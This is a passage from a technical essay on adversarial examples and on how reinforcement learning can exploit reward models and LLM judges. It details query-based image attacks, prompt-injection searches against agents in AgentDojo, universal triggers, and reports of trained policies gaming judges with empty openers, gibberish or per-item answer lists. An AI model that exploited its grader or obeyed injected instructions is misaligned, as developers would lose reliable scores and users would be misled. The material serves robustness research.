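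Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute the exploits to how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if the features overlap, which does little harm while only a few are active. An attacker activates many unrelated features at once, so that their small overlaps with the target add up. In toy networks that stored 100 features in 20 units, more overlap generally meant more vulnerability, and training on attacks reduced the overlap. For a real image network, they had only indirect measurements and could not vary the overlap. If this account is right, the worst exploits are unusual mixtures of features, which a policy writing ordinary prose would rarely find.

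### Image models in 2026

The main defense is still adversarial training, in which developers run PGD on the training images and teach the network to classify the results correctly. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used it to reach 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of 186 robust models, lists the best at 75.28% when each pixel may change by up to 8/255. That model gets 93.6% on unaltered images, against 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. A stronger attack could lower the 75.28%, since these figures reflect only the exploits that current attacks find. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which covers models trained on up to 22 billion images, found that the gains from more data level off logarithmically.

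Resistance to small changes also doesn't guarantee good judgment on other inputs. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. People mostly agreed with each other, but none of the four classifiers used matched their choices clearly more often than the rest. Each matched about half the time, and the average had to be about 50% because one of the two disagreeing classifiers always matched the person's choice.

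Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Adversarial training corrects a network only on images very close to its training images. A reward model made robust to small rewordings could likewise still give inaccurate scores to responses unlike any in its training data.

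## Searching inputs with scores alone

PGD and GCG both need the scorer's gradient, while reinforcement learning usually gets only one number per response. Since about 2017, attackers with only scores have usually been able to find adversarial inputs for image classifiers, so the lack of a gradient probably doesn't keep policy training safe from them.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

The obvious way to estimate a gradient from scores is by finite differences. The attacker scores the image with one pixel value slightly raised and then slightly lowered, divides the difference in score by the difference in pixel value, and repeats this for each remaining value. A 224 × 224 color image has 150,528 values, so a full estimate takes 301,056 queries (requests for a score), and the attacker needs a new estimate after every step. *ZOO* (2017) made this practical by working on a few values at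 a time. It did about as well as a leading white-box attack but needed more iterations.

Changing every value at once, at random, is much cheaper. The attacker makes many noisy copies of the image, scores each one, and moves the image toward the noise in the copies that scored well. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) gives the mathematics, which works for any score F and any distribution π(z | φ) that one can sample from. Here z is the thing that gets a score, and φ is whatever the searcher can adjust. The goal is to raise the average score, whose gradient is

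$$\nabla_\phi \, \mathbb{E}[F(z)] = \int F(z) \, \nabla_\phi \pi(z \mid \phi) \, dz = \int F(z) \, \pi(z \mid \phi) \, \nabla_\phi \log \pi(z \mid \phi) \, dz = \mathbb{E}\big[F(z) \, \nabla_\phi \log \pi(z \mid \phi)\big]$$

The second step works because the derivative of log π is the derivative of π divided by π. In the final expression, F is just a number that multiplies the derivative of log π, so we don't need to differentiate F. The scorer could therefore be a neural network, a computer program or a person.

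To attack an image x, let φ be x itself, and let z be a noisy copy x + σδ, where δ is standard bell-curve noise and σ sets its size. Then the gradient of log π is δ/σ, and averaging over n copies gives

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}[F] \approx \frac{1}{n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} F(x + \sigma\delta_i) \, \delta_i$$

For policy training, let φ be the policy's weights θ, and let z be a response y to a prompt p. The same identity becomes

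$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}[r(p, y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[r(p, y) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid p)\big]$$

which is the policy gradient, the formula underlying most reinforcement learning on language models. The image attacker multiplies random noise by its score, and the developer multiplies the gradient for a random response by its score. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses the identity in a third way, by adding the noise to a policy's weights instead of its actions, and describes the two methods as quite similar.

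One difference favors policy training. The developer has the policy's weights and can compute the gradient of log π exactly, so only the scorer is a black box. Having billions of weights therefore doesn't by itself make the estimate noisier. Another difference works against it. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens,

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid p) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid p, y_{<t})$$

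so one score multiplies every token's term. If a 500-token response scores well because of three odd words, the update makes all 500 tokens more likely, and the three words stand out only after many more responses.

### What image attacks cost

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) used the noisy-copy estimate to attack Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. For each of 1,000 photographs, they picked a wrong class at random. The attack had to make the network choose that class without changing any pixel value by more than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. It succeeded 99.2% of the time, with a median of 11,550 queries. That is about 2% of the 536,406 queries needed for a single finite-difference gradient on Inception v3, which takes larger images.

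This works even though each step used only 50 noisy copies to estimate the gradient over 268,203 values. Such an estimate is almost at right angles to the true gradient, but its small correct part adds up over the roughly 230 steps of a typical attack, while the errors mostly cancel.

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, measured how inaccurate a gradient can be and still produce a successful attack. They took a single fast-gradient-sign step in which a random 20% of the signs were correct and the rest were chosen at random. The classifier still got more than 60% of the images wrong. The weighted-sum example helps explain this result. If an attacker knows 20% of the signs and guesses the others, about 60% are right and 40% wrong, so the score moves a fifth as far as it would with the true gradient. With 10,000 inputs, the score rises by 1, compared with 5 when every sign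 is correct and about 0.05 for a typical random change.

Ilyas and colleagues also proved that the noisy-copy estimate is close to the best possible for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. They improved on it by using the facts that the gradient changes little from one step to the next and that neighboring pixels tend to have similar gradients. On the easier task of causing any misclassification within 10,000 queries, the failure rate fell from 22.2% to 4.6%. On images where the older method already succeeded, the average number of queries fell from 1,735 to 703.

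Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, dropped the gradient estimate. Their attack covers the image in faint vertical stripes, then repeatedly picks a random square, shifts its color as far as the limit allows, and keeps the change if the score improves. It needed an average of 73 queries to make the classifier ResNet-50 give any wrong answer. Against another network, VGG-16, the median was one query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half the images. When the attack changed scattered pixels independently instead of squares, the average against ResNet-50 rose to 401. Random search is much faster when it proposes the kind of change the scorer is sensitive to.

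Forcing a particular wrong answer takes more queries than causing any error at all. Against Inception v3, Square Attack needed an average of 197 queries to cause any error and 4,584 to force a chosen class. The second figure is probably the better guide to reward models, because an exploit there has to raise one particular score.

| Attack on Inception v3, chosen wrong class | Feedback | Success rate | Median queries |
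|---|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | Scores for all classes | 100% | 2,859 |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Top class and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Top class only | 90% | 2.7 million |

When the attack could see only labels and not scores, it needed more than 200 times as many queries. It had to build its own score by making 50 slightly noisy copies of an image and counting how many still got the target label. It used that share to measure how close the image was to getting the label reliably.

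A better algorithm recovered some of that loss. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and work back toward the original photograph:

1. Search along the line between the two images, halving the interval each time, to find a point just on the wrong side of the boundary where the label changes.
2. Make many small random changes at that point, and note which ones keep the wrong label.
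3. Average the changes that kept it, minus those that lost it, to estimate the direction that leads away from the boundary.
4. Step in that direction, then return to the first step.

After 20,000 queries against a ResNet classifier, the median altered photograph differed from the original by about half a brightness level out of 255 per value, which is comparable to the distortion from a strong white-box attack. But when the attacker was aiming for a specific wrong class, the changes were still about 13 times as large after the same number of queries.

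### An image attacker trained by reinforcement learning

These attacks start afresh on every image, while a policy carries what it has learned from one prompt to the next. Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Agents*, built an image attacker that learns across images. Their policy receives an image, its true label and the classifier's scores. It picks five of the image's 3,072 values and changes each by up to 0.05. It is rewarded by how much this lowers the classifier's confidence in the true label, and the attack discards any change that doesn't lower that confidence. They trained policies against three classifiers on each of two sets of small images, then tested the policies on images held out from training.

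The policies did about as well on new images as on the training images, so they had learned something general about how to fool each classifier. With the same limit on total distortion, they beat Square Attack in four of the six comparisons, by 3 to 12 percentage points, and lost the other two by 3 points. The paper's headline advantage of 17 points comes from a second version of the attacker with no fixed limit, which altered images more than Square Attack (an average distortion of 0.42, against 0.30). The figure of 31% fewer queries comes from the same comparison and excludes the queries used in training.

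This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning on scores can find adversarial examples and reuse the method on new inputs, but it is weaker evidence about language models. Training raised the success rate by 13% at most, so an untrained policy must already have succeeded in something like half its attacks on the weakest classifier. Most of that success came from the rule that discards unhelpful changes. A language model in ordinary RLHF can't discard unhelpful words this way, because it receives a score only after completing the response. The image attacker could also change any pixel without having to keep the image plausible.

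### Random and gradient-guided search on text

The gradient may help much less in text. GCG uses it only to shortlist replacement tokens, and because the gradient is unreliable for a change as large as swapping a token, the shortlist may be little better than a random selection.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested this on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read during its work, such as an email, in the hope that the agent will obey them. The tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where a program checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's instruction, for example by sending a particular email. The search placed 15 adjustable tokens before the hidden instruction and 15 after it, and tried 256 candidate replacements in each of 800 rounds. The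 goal was to make the agent begin its reply by agreeing to the instruction.

They then reran the search with randomly chosen replacements, keeping everything else the same. The target was Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Attacks from the random version succeeded about 33% of the time, compared with about 25% for the gradient version. Over four independent runs per task, the random version succeeded at least once on about 67% of tasks, and the gradient version on about 50%.

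The comparison used 40 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, drawn from two of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. The 67% and 50% correspond to about 27 and 20 combinations. The gap is only about one and a half standard errors, so it doesn't establish that random proposals are better, but it is decent evidence that the gradient gave no large advantage on this model. Hofer and colleagues note that RAILS, another search method that uses no gradients, has matched gradient-based jailbreaks.

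The random version also had plenty of information. Each run could score about 200,000 candidates, and each round built on the best string so far. The score was the probability of a particular reply, which rises with even slight progress. Policy training has the scores but no equivalent of this one-token-at-a-time comparison. Both searches optimized how likely the agent was to say it would obey, but the experiment compared how often it actually obeyed. The gradient might have been better at raising that probability without producing more successful attacks.

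Hofer and colleagues also tried a black-box attack called TAP, in which one language model writes injections in ordinary English, a second rates from 1 to 10 how well each one worked, and the first revises them. With GPT-5 as the writer, TAP succeeded 44.6% of the time against Qwen3-4B, compared with 23.0% for GCG. But on AgentDojo's office tasks, a version of GCG that optimized one string for many tasks did as well as TAP or better. The comparison is also weak evidence about the value of gradients, because GPT-5 brings a lot of prior information about what works on language models. Good proposals seem to make up for a lot of missing information about the scorer, as the squares do in Square Attack.

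A policy in RLHF also starts with good proposals if the exploits are things that a fluent writer might say, but its fluency makes it worse at finding exploits that are strings of unrelated tokens.

### Flat scores, all-or-nothing rewards and noise

If every noisy copy of an image gets the same score, a search that relies on scores has no information about which way to go. This is why attacks that get only a label work at the boundary where the label changes. If the noise has size σ per value, it typically moves a copy only about σ toward the boundary, however many values the image has. About 2.3% of copies cross a boundary 2σ away, which is enough to learn from, but only one in 3.5 million crosses a boundary 5σ away.

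Flat regions can hinder gradient methods more than random search, which takes larger steps. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a digit classifier whose gradients were known to mislead PGD. At one limit on how much the input could change, the classifier still got 36% of digits right after PGD had tried 100 starting points, but only 2.4% after a single run of Square Attack. So a failed white-box search doesn't prove that a search using only scores would fail too.

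All-or-nothing rewards also create flat regions. Suppose a program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the policy is right 1% of the time. If it writes eight responses to a prompt, all eight will score 0 about 92% of the time, and the policy will learn nothing from comparing them. The same applies to an exploit that is rewarded only when it is complete. If the exploit is very rare, even a perfect estimate of the slope would help little. Suppose a policy chooses between two responses according to a single adjustable number, and picks the exploit with probability P. The slope of P with respect to that number is P(1 − P), which is about one in a million when P is one in a million.

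Reward models usually give graded scores, so a partial exploit may earn part of the extra reward. That makes them easier to train against than a pass-or-fail check, and probably easier to exploit step by step. TAP's judge also gave partial credit, so that the search could make gradual progress.

Noisy scores are a separate problem for finite differences. A smaller step gives a more accurate slope if the scores are exact, but any random error in the scores is divided by the step size. If the scores vary by 0.01 and the step is 0.001, the error in the slope is around 10. Attacks that get only labels are especially sensitive to noise, because one wrong label can send the halving search to the wrong part of the line. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts HopSkipJumpAttack to classifiers whose labels vary at random.

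A search can still work with a noisy score, though. Only 52.3% of the attacks on Qwen3-4B that TAP's judge marked as successful really were, yet TAP still beat GCG. The judge very rarely missed a real success, so the search wasted effort on failed attacks but seldom discarded a successful one.

In policy training, much of the noise comes from the responses themselves. Two responses to the same prompt differ in hundreds of tokens, and the score reflects all of them together. If 500 tokens contribute equally and independently to the score, the effect of any one token is about 1/22 as large as the combined variation from the others. Developers reduce the noise by subtracting the average score for the prompt, and Chen and colleagues subtract the average answer in their attack for the same reason. This removes the part of the score common to all the responses, but not the variation between them.

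The remaining noise averages out only over many responses. A habit that raises the score on every prompt, such as writing at greater length, is reinforced on all of them. With 31,000 prompts, as in InstructGPT's training, its effect stands out from the noise about 176 times as clearly as it would in a single response. A string that inflates the score on only one prompt can be discovered only from the few responses to that prompt. Training on scores alone should therefore find exploits that work on almost every prompt long before it finds those that work on only one.

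## Exploits that must work on many inputs at once

If training on scores mostly reinforces exploits that work on nearly every prompt, it matters how effective such exploits can be. An attacker who can compute a new alteration for each input should do better than one who must use the same alteration on every input. In experiments on images and text that measured this difference, a single fixed alteration was surprisingly effective.

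### One pattern for every photograph

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one faint pattern that would change a classifier's label for most photographs. They built it from 10,000 images:

1. Start with a blank pattern v.
2. Add v to the next image. If the classifier's label changes, move on.
3. If it doesn't, find the smallest extra change that pushes the image over the boundary into another class, and add that change to v.
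4. If v is now over the size limit, pull it back to the limit.
5. Keep passing through the images until v changes the label for a large enough share of them.

The patterns could change each color value in a photograph by at most 10 levels out of 255. They changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new photographs, depending on which of six networks they attacked. A pattern built from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of GoogLeNet's 1,000 classes, changed GoogLeNet's labels on more than 30% of new images.

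A pattern that must work on many images has to be larger than one tailored to a single image. Size here means the pattern's length as a vector of numbers. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues capped one set of universal patterns at a length of 2,000, while photographs average about 50,000. They estimated that a random change would need a length of about 20,000 to fool the classifier. In theory, that is √d times the length of the smallest change that works for a given image, where d is the number of values in the image. With d around 150,000, the smallest tailored change has a length of about 52. The universal pattern was therefore about 40 times as large as a tailored one, but a tenth as large as a random one. The factor of 40 may be too high, because the algorithm doesn't search for the smallest universal pattern.

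Different images share many of their weaknesses. If the class boundaries near them faced in unrelated directions, a universal pattern would have to be about as large as a random change. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest change that fooled the classifier on each of many images, then looked for directions that these changes had in common. A random vector built from the 100 most important common directions fooled the classifier on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random vector of the same length chosen from all directions and about 85% for the optimized pattern.

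They also tried to repair a network by retraining it on images that carried universal patterns. A newly computed pattern then fooled it 76% of the time, down from 94%. After a second round of retraining the rate was 80%, and further rounds didn't help. This supports Gleave's side of the argument about correcting exploits as they appear, although the attacker here had the network's gradient in every round.

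### Universal triggers in text

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, did the same for text. Their search starts with a trigger such as "the the the" and attaches it to every input in a batch. For the token at position i, represented by the vector e_i, it looks for the replacement vector e′ that minimizes

$$(e' - e_i)^\top \, \nabla_{e_i} L$$

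where L is the average loss over the batch, measured against the answer the attacker wants. As in GCG, this only produces a shortlist, and the search runs the model on the shortlisted tokens to choose among them. It then repeats with a new batch. Averaging over the batch is what makes the trigger universal, because a token that helps on only one input barely changes the average.

Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86% to 29%. In the SNLI dataset, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Adding "nobody" to the second sentence lowered one model's accuracy on true implications from 89% to 0.03%. It also lowered a second model's accuracy from 91% to 0.5%, even though the search had never used that model.

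"Nobody" works because of how people wrote the dataset. It had the strongest statistical association with contradiction of any word in the second sentences. Wallace and colleagues could produce triggers from such statistics alone. One of these, "no", cut accuracy on implications to about 2%. Such an exploit is a feature, in the sense used for adversarial images, and someone with the training data could find it without access to the model. Other triggers were harder to explain. Word associations accounted for only part of the effect of one trigger that made a model answer "new york" to 47% of "where" questions in a reading test.

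Most of these triggers are obvious nonsense. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple checks can catch them, and looks for natural-sounding triggers instead. Universal exploits also exist for models that score reasoning. Tiwari and colleagues found that a single optimized vector could raise a process reward model's scores across a batch of flawed solutions.

### Networks trained to produce perturbations

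A policy can output a different string for each prompt. The closest equivalent for images is a network that takes a picture as input and outputs an alteration for it. Training searches for exploits by adjusting the network's weights, usually using the classifier's gradient.

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a network g to minimize

$$\sum_{i} \Big[ \beta \, L_X\big(g(x_i), x_i\big) + L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), f(x_i)\big) \Big]$$

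where f is the frozen classifier. The first term penalizes visible changes to the image. The second is low when the classifier puts the attacker's chosen class first and leaves the other classes in their original order. On handwritten digits, their most successful design fooled the classifier 69% of the time with a strong penalty on changes and 96% with a weak one.

These exploits were mostly specific to the classifier under attack. In one test, the altered digits fooled that classifier 82.5% of the time but fooled four others only 8% to 29% of the time. This is evidence that a trained network can find bugs specific to one model, and it makes it less safe to assume that a second reward model would share whatever a policy exploits in the first. On photographs, one attack network learned to add nearly the same ghostly piece of a soccer ball to every picture, although it could have altered each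 one differently. Other network designs did vary their changes from picture to picture.

*Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) compared generators trained to turn fixed noise into a single universal pattern with generators trained to compute a pattern from each photograph. In both cases, no pixel value could change by more than 10 levels out of 255.

| Target network and goal | One pattern for all images | A pattern for each image |
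|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, change the label | 83.7% | 80.8% |
| VGG-19, change the label | 80.1% | 84.1% |
| Inception v3, change the label | 82.7% | 98.3% |
| Inception v3, force a chosen class | 52.0% | 89.1% |

Access to the individual image helped most when the attack had to force a particular class. The universal patterns for that task contained shapes that resembled the target class, which again suggests that the attacks exploit features rather than bugs.

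The VGG-16 result looks odd. A generator that sees the image could ignore it and output the universal pattern every time, so an ideal one would never do worse. The one that Poursaeed and colleagues trained did do worse, so the limit was the generator or its training, and not a lack of exploits. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of shortfall an amortization gap. For a score r and alterations δ within the size limit, it is

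$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\delta} \, r(x + \delta)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_x\Big[r\big(x + g_\theta(x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average score a perfect search would reach by handling each image separately, and the second is the trained network's average score. The gap between them can't be negative. It may arise because the network is too small to represent the best alteration for every image, because training stops early or gets stuck, or because what the network learned doesn't carry over to new images.

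A rough estimate of its size comes from the score-only attack on Inception v3 by Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues. It searched separately for each image and forced a chosen class 99.2% of the time, compared with 89.1% for the generator, which had the gradient during training. The per-image attack could change each value slightly more (by up to 0.05, against 0.039) and used different target classes, so the true gap may be less than 10 points. The generator was faster, taking 0.28 milliseconds per image.

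Raising the limit from 10 levels to 13 increased the per-image generator's success against VGG-16 from 81% to 88.5%. Policies usually have no hard limit on how far a response can move from the original, so they may be able to make up for imprecise exploits with larger changes.

### A training run that fooled its judge

Baluja and Fischer point out that their networks could also learn from a reward, without the classifier's gradient. Something similar happened by accident in a language-model training run.

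In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer questions. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged each response. It received the question, a reference answer and the response, and output YES or NO to whether the response matched the reference. The policy generated four responses to each of 30,000 questions, and training used a weak KL penalty (β = 0.01).

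During the run, responses shrank to under 30 tokens and the KL divergence rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 other questions. For 94% of them, its entire response was "Thought Process:". Nearly all its other responses were similar openers, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these empty responses correct.

The policy probably didn't have to search far, because answers often begin with such phrases and it only needed to stop after one. A two-word response also spreads the credit for a good score over few tokens, which makes the useful ones easy to reinforce. The run scored about 120,000 responses. If one in a thousand had stopped after the opener, and the judge had accepted 90% of those, the policy would have been rewarded more than 100 times even if such responses had never become more common.

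The researchers then tested ten "master keys", including openers, punctuation marks and a blank space, on other judges using five sets of questions. None contains an answer, so every YES from a judge is a false positive.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
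| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 160,000 ordinary judgments | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus 20,000 empty openers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

A survey, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), cites rates as high as 80–90% for a group of models that includes GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4, but the original results for those three are much lower, and the models are now old. The more lasting lesson is that Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict what would happen in training. On those answers, it agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did (0.88 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement).

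Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question and compare their own answer with the reference, ignoring the response. In support of this, removing the question from the judge's prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate from 88% to zero on grade-school mathematics, though only from 62% to 50% on a set of general reasoning questions.

To fix this, they cut 20,000 model-written solutions down to the first sentence, labeled them all NO, and added them to the training data for a new judge. The fix worked against the ten master keys, none of which was in the training data. However, training on ordinary judgments had already removed most of the problem, as the table shows. They tested the judge on fixed strings instead of training a new policy against it, which would have been a much harder test.

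Later work has found more cases. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent in training learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions, which led the judge to accept failed attempts. Adding a style check stopped this. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) studies training against programs that check whether a response follows instructions. Responses that passed the checks using superficial tricks, such as very brief text or templated openings, grew from 4.5% of the total to 40.1%.

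*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict such failures before training. The number of times a policy gets rewarded for an exploit in one step is roughly

$$N \times p \times a$$

where N is the number of responses per step, p is how often the policy already produces the exploit, and a is how often the judge accepts it. With p at 4% and a at 10%, its set-up gives about one reward per step, or 300 over a full run, which was about the scale at which training exploited a deliberately flawed judge. This helps explain the conclusion of *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, that how often a scorer errs matters less than whether the policy can exploit the errors.

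### Gibberish that works on almost every prompt

"Thought Process:" is something a language model might plausibly write. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested whether training could also lead a policy to gibberish. To remove the policy's tendency to produce sensible text, they applied a fixed random substitution to the whole vocabulary, so that each token the policy wrote became another token before it reached the reward model, and fluent English became nonsense. They then trained the policy on the scores alone, using 10,000 prompts and no KL penalty.

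The target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on a public test of reward models. Before training, the scrambled responses averaged −18 and outscored an answer by GPT-5 about 1% of the time. After training, they averaged +44, compared with +17 for GPT-5, and outscored it in all 800 attempts over 100 new prompts. One response to a request for a story about a girl and her dog repeated programming terms such as "BrowserAnimationModule". Sequences of random tokens averaged −3 and never outscored GPT-5, so the reward model doesn't give high scores to just any nonsense.

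This is strong evidence that gibberish exploits can work across prompts and that training weights on scores can find them. It doesn't show that ordinary RLHF would find them, because every response here was nonsense from the first step. An ordinary policy starts with fluent text and would have to become much less fluent before it produced similar responses.

### Exploits that depend on the prompt

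*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) defines a hack separately for each prompt, as an incorrect response that the scorer accepts. A universal string must be a hack for nearly every prompt, so it cannot exploit a flaw that requires different words for each one.

The SNLI models had such a flaw. They seem to have been more likely to predict "implies" when the two sentences shared many words. An attacker who can see the first sentence could copy words from it into the second, but a fixed trigger can't do this because its words are the same for every input. Wallace and colleagues suspect this is why their triggers did poorly at turning contradictions into implications, lowering accuracy on contradictions by only 8 to 19 points.

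A policy can copy from the prompt, so it needs only a rule that produces a suitable hack for each prompt. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) similarly counts image generators as universal attacks because one trained generator works on any picture. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a language-model example in puzzles that ask for a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained by reinforcement learning often used the same trick across puzzles, listing the answer for each individual train instead of giving a rule. The verifier accepted these lists, which differed from puzzle to puzzle, because they gave the right labels.

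Exploits that follow no learnable rule remain hard for a policy to find. An example is a nonsense string that GCG finds for one input and that fails on all others. The policy would have to memorize the string, which doesn't help on a new prompt, or search for a new one each time. A model that reasons at length before answering might do some of that search, since it can search directly as it reasons and isn't limited to what it learned in training.

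## Restricting the search to plausible inputs

Some of the strangeness of adversarial images may come from the search, which is free to try implausible inputs, rather than from the scorer. Image researchers have tested this by maximizing the same kind of class score with stronger or weaker built-in assumptions about what pictures look like.

### From raw pixels to robust classifiers

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, tried the search with almost no prior. They targeted AlexNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They started from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise and followed the gradient until AlexNet was 99.99% confident in the chosen class. The resulting images were mostly unrecognizable. Penalizing extreme pixel values lowered AlexNet's confidence slightly but made the images more recognizable,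 so even a crude prior helps.

The same search produces very different pictures on an adversarially trained classifier. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) drew the gradient as an image. It looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for robust ones it followed edges and other features that people notice. Researchers call this a perceptually aligned gradient. When PGD was allowed to make much larger changes than in training, its results on robust networks often looked like real members of another class. Tsipras and colleagues think this is because adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes that people also ignore, so the choice of those changes acts as a prior about human perception.

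Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used this to generate pictures. They fitted a bell-curve distribution to the real images of a class, drew a blurry starting image x₀ from it, and solved

$$x = \arg\min_{\|x' - x_0\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(x', y)$$

where L is the classifier's error on the target class y. The pictures looked fairly realistic, although the classifier was only 45% accurate.

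The images also beat BigGAN, a leading generator of the time, by 259 to 233 on the Inception Score, which is higher for images that a separate classifier labels confidently. But on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones and should be low, they got 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues attribute the high Inception Score to their images being essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too. So a search can produce realistic pictures and still exploit a scorer it never had access to.

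The blurry starting images probably explain part of the realism, since they already had the colors and rough layout of the class. When Salvatore and colleagues started from pure noise, even robust networks rarely produced recognizable pictures.

### Guiding a generative model

A diffusion model supplies a much stronger prior. It learns to remove noise from pictures, and generates a new one by starting with pure noise and taking many small denoising steps. At each step it predicts a bell curve for the slightly cleaner picture, with mean μ and covariance Σ. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, shifted that mean along a classifier's gradient:

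$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu + s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t),\; \Sigma\big)$$

Here x_t is the current noisy picture, p(y | x_t) is the probability the classifier gives to the target class y, and s is the guidance strength. The mean moves the picture toward pictures that are likely under the diffusion model, and the added term moves it toward the target class.

Multiplying the gradient of log p by s gives the gradient of log pˢ, so the method approximately samples from a distribution proportional to

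$$p(x) \, p(y \mid x)^{s}$$

At s = 0 the classifier has no effect. At s = 1 this is Bayes' rule, which gives the conditional sampling that one side of the faces argument recommended. Larger values give the classifier more weight. If two pictures are equally realistic and the classifier gives one 90% and the other 45%, the first is twice as likely at s = 1 and 1,024 times as likely at s = 10. The ideal solution for RLHF has the same form, with s = 1/β when the reward is log p(y | x), so the KL penalty acts as a prior for language models.

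Dhariwal and Nichol found that s = 1 was too weak for a generator trained without class labels. With corgis as the target class, the classifier gave the finished pictures about a 50% chance of belonging to the class, but they didn't look like corgis. At s = 10, that probability rose to nearly 100% and the pictures were recognizable as corgis. In the table, precision is the share of generated pictures that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real pictures that fall within the range of generated ones.

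| Generator | Strength s | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without class labels | none | 26.2 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Without class labels | 1 | 33.0 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Without class labels | 10 | 12.0 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| With class labels | none | 10.9 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| With class labels | 1 | 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| With class labels | 10 | 9.1 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

Stronger guidance mostly reduced diversity rather than realism. Dhariwal and Nichol write that they could raise the strength tenfold without getting adversarial examples. This is decent evidence that a good prior removes much of the strangeness from optimized inputs, but weaker evidence about whether the search can reach anything new, because the diffusion model's training data already included many corgis.

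*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) points out that classifier guidance can be read as a gradient-based attack on the classifier, which raises the question of whether guided pictures do well on classifier-based measures, such as FID, for that reason. Its own method uses no classifier and instead mixes the predictions of a diffusion model that is given the class with those of one that isn't. This also produces very realistic pictures, so fooling a classifier isn't necessary for high quality.

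The prior may be only part of the reason guidance works. Dhariwal and Nichol trained their classifier on pictures at every level of noise, which may have improved its gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found a similar effect: gradients were perceptually aligned in classifiers made robust by randomized smoothing, which averages a network's answers over noisy copies of the input. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) used an adversarially trained classifier as the guide, which gave better pictures than an ordinary one.

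### What makes a gradient usable

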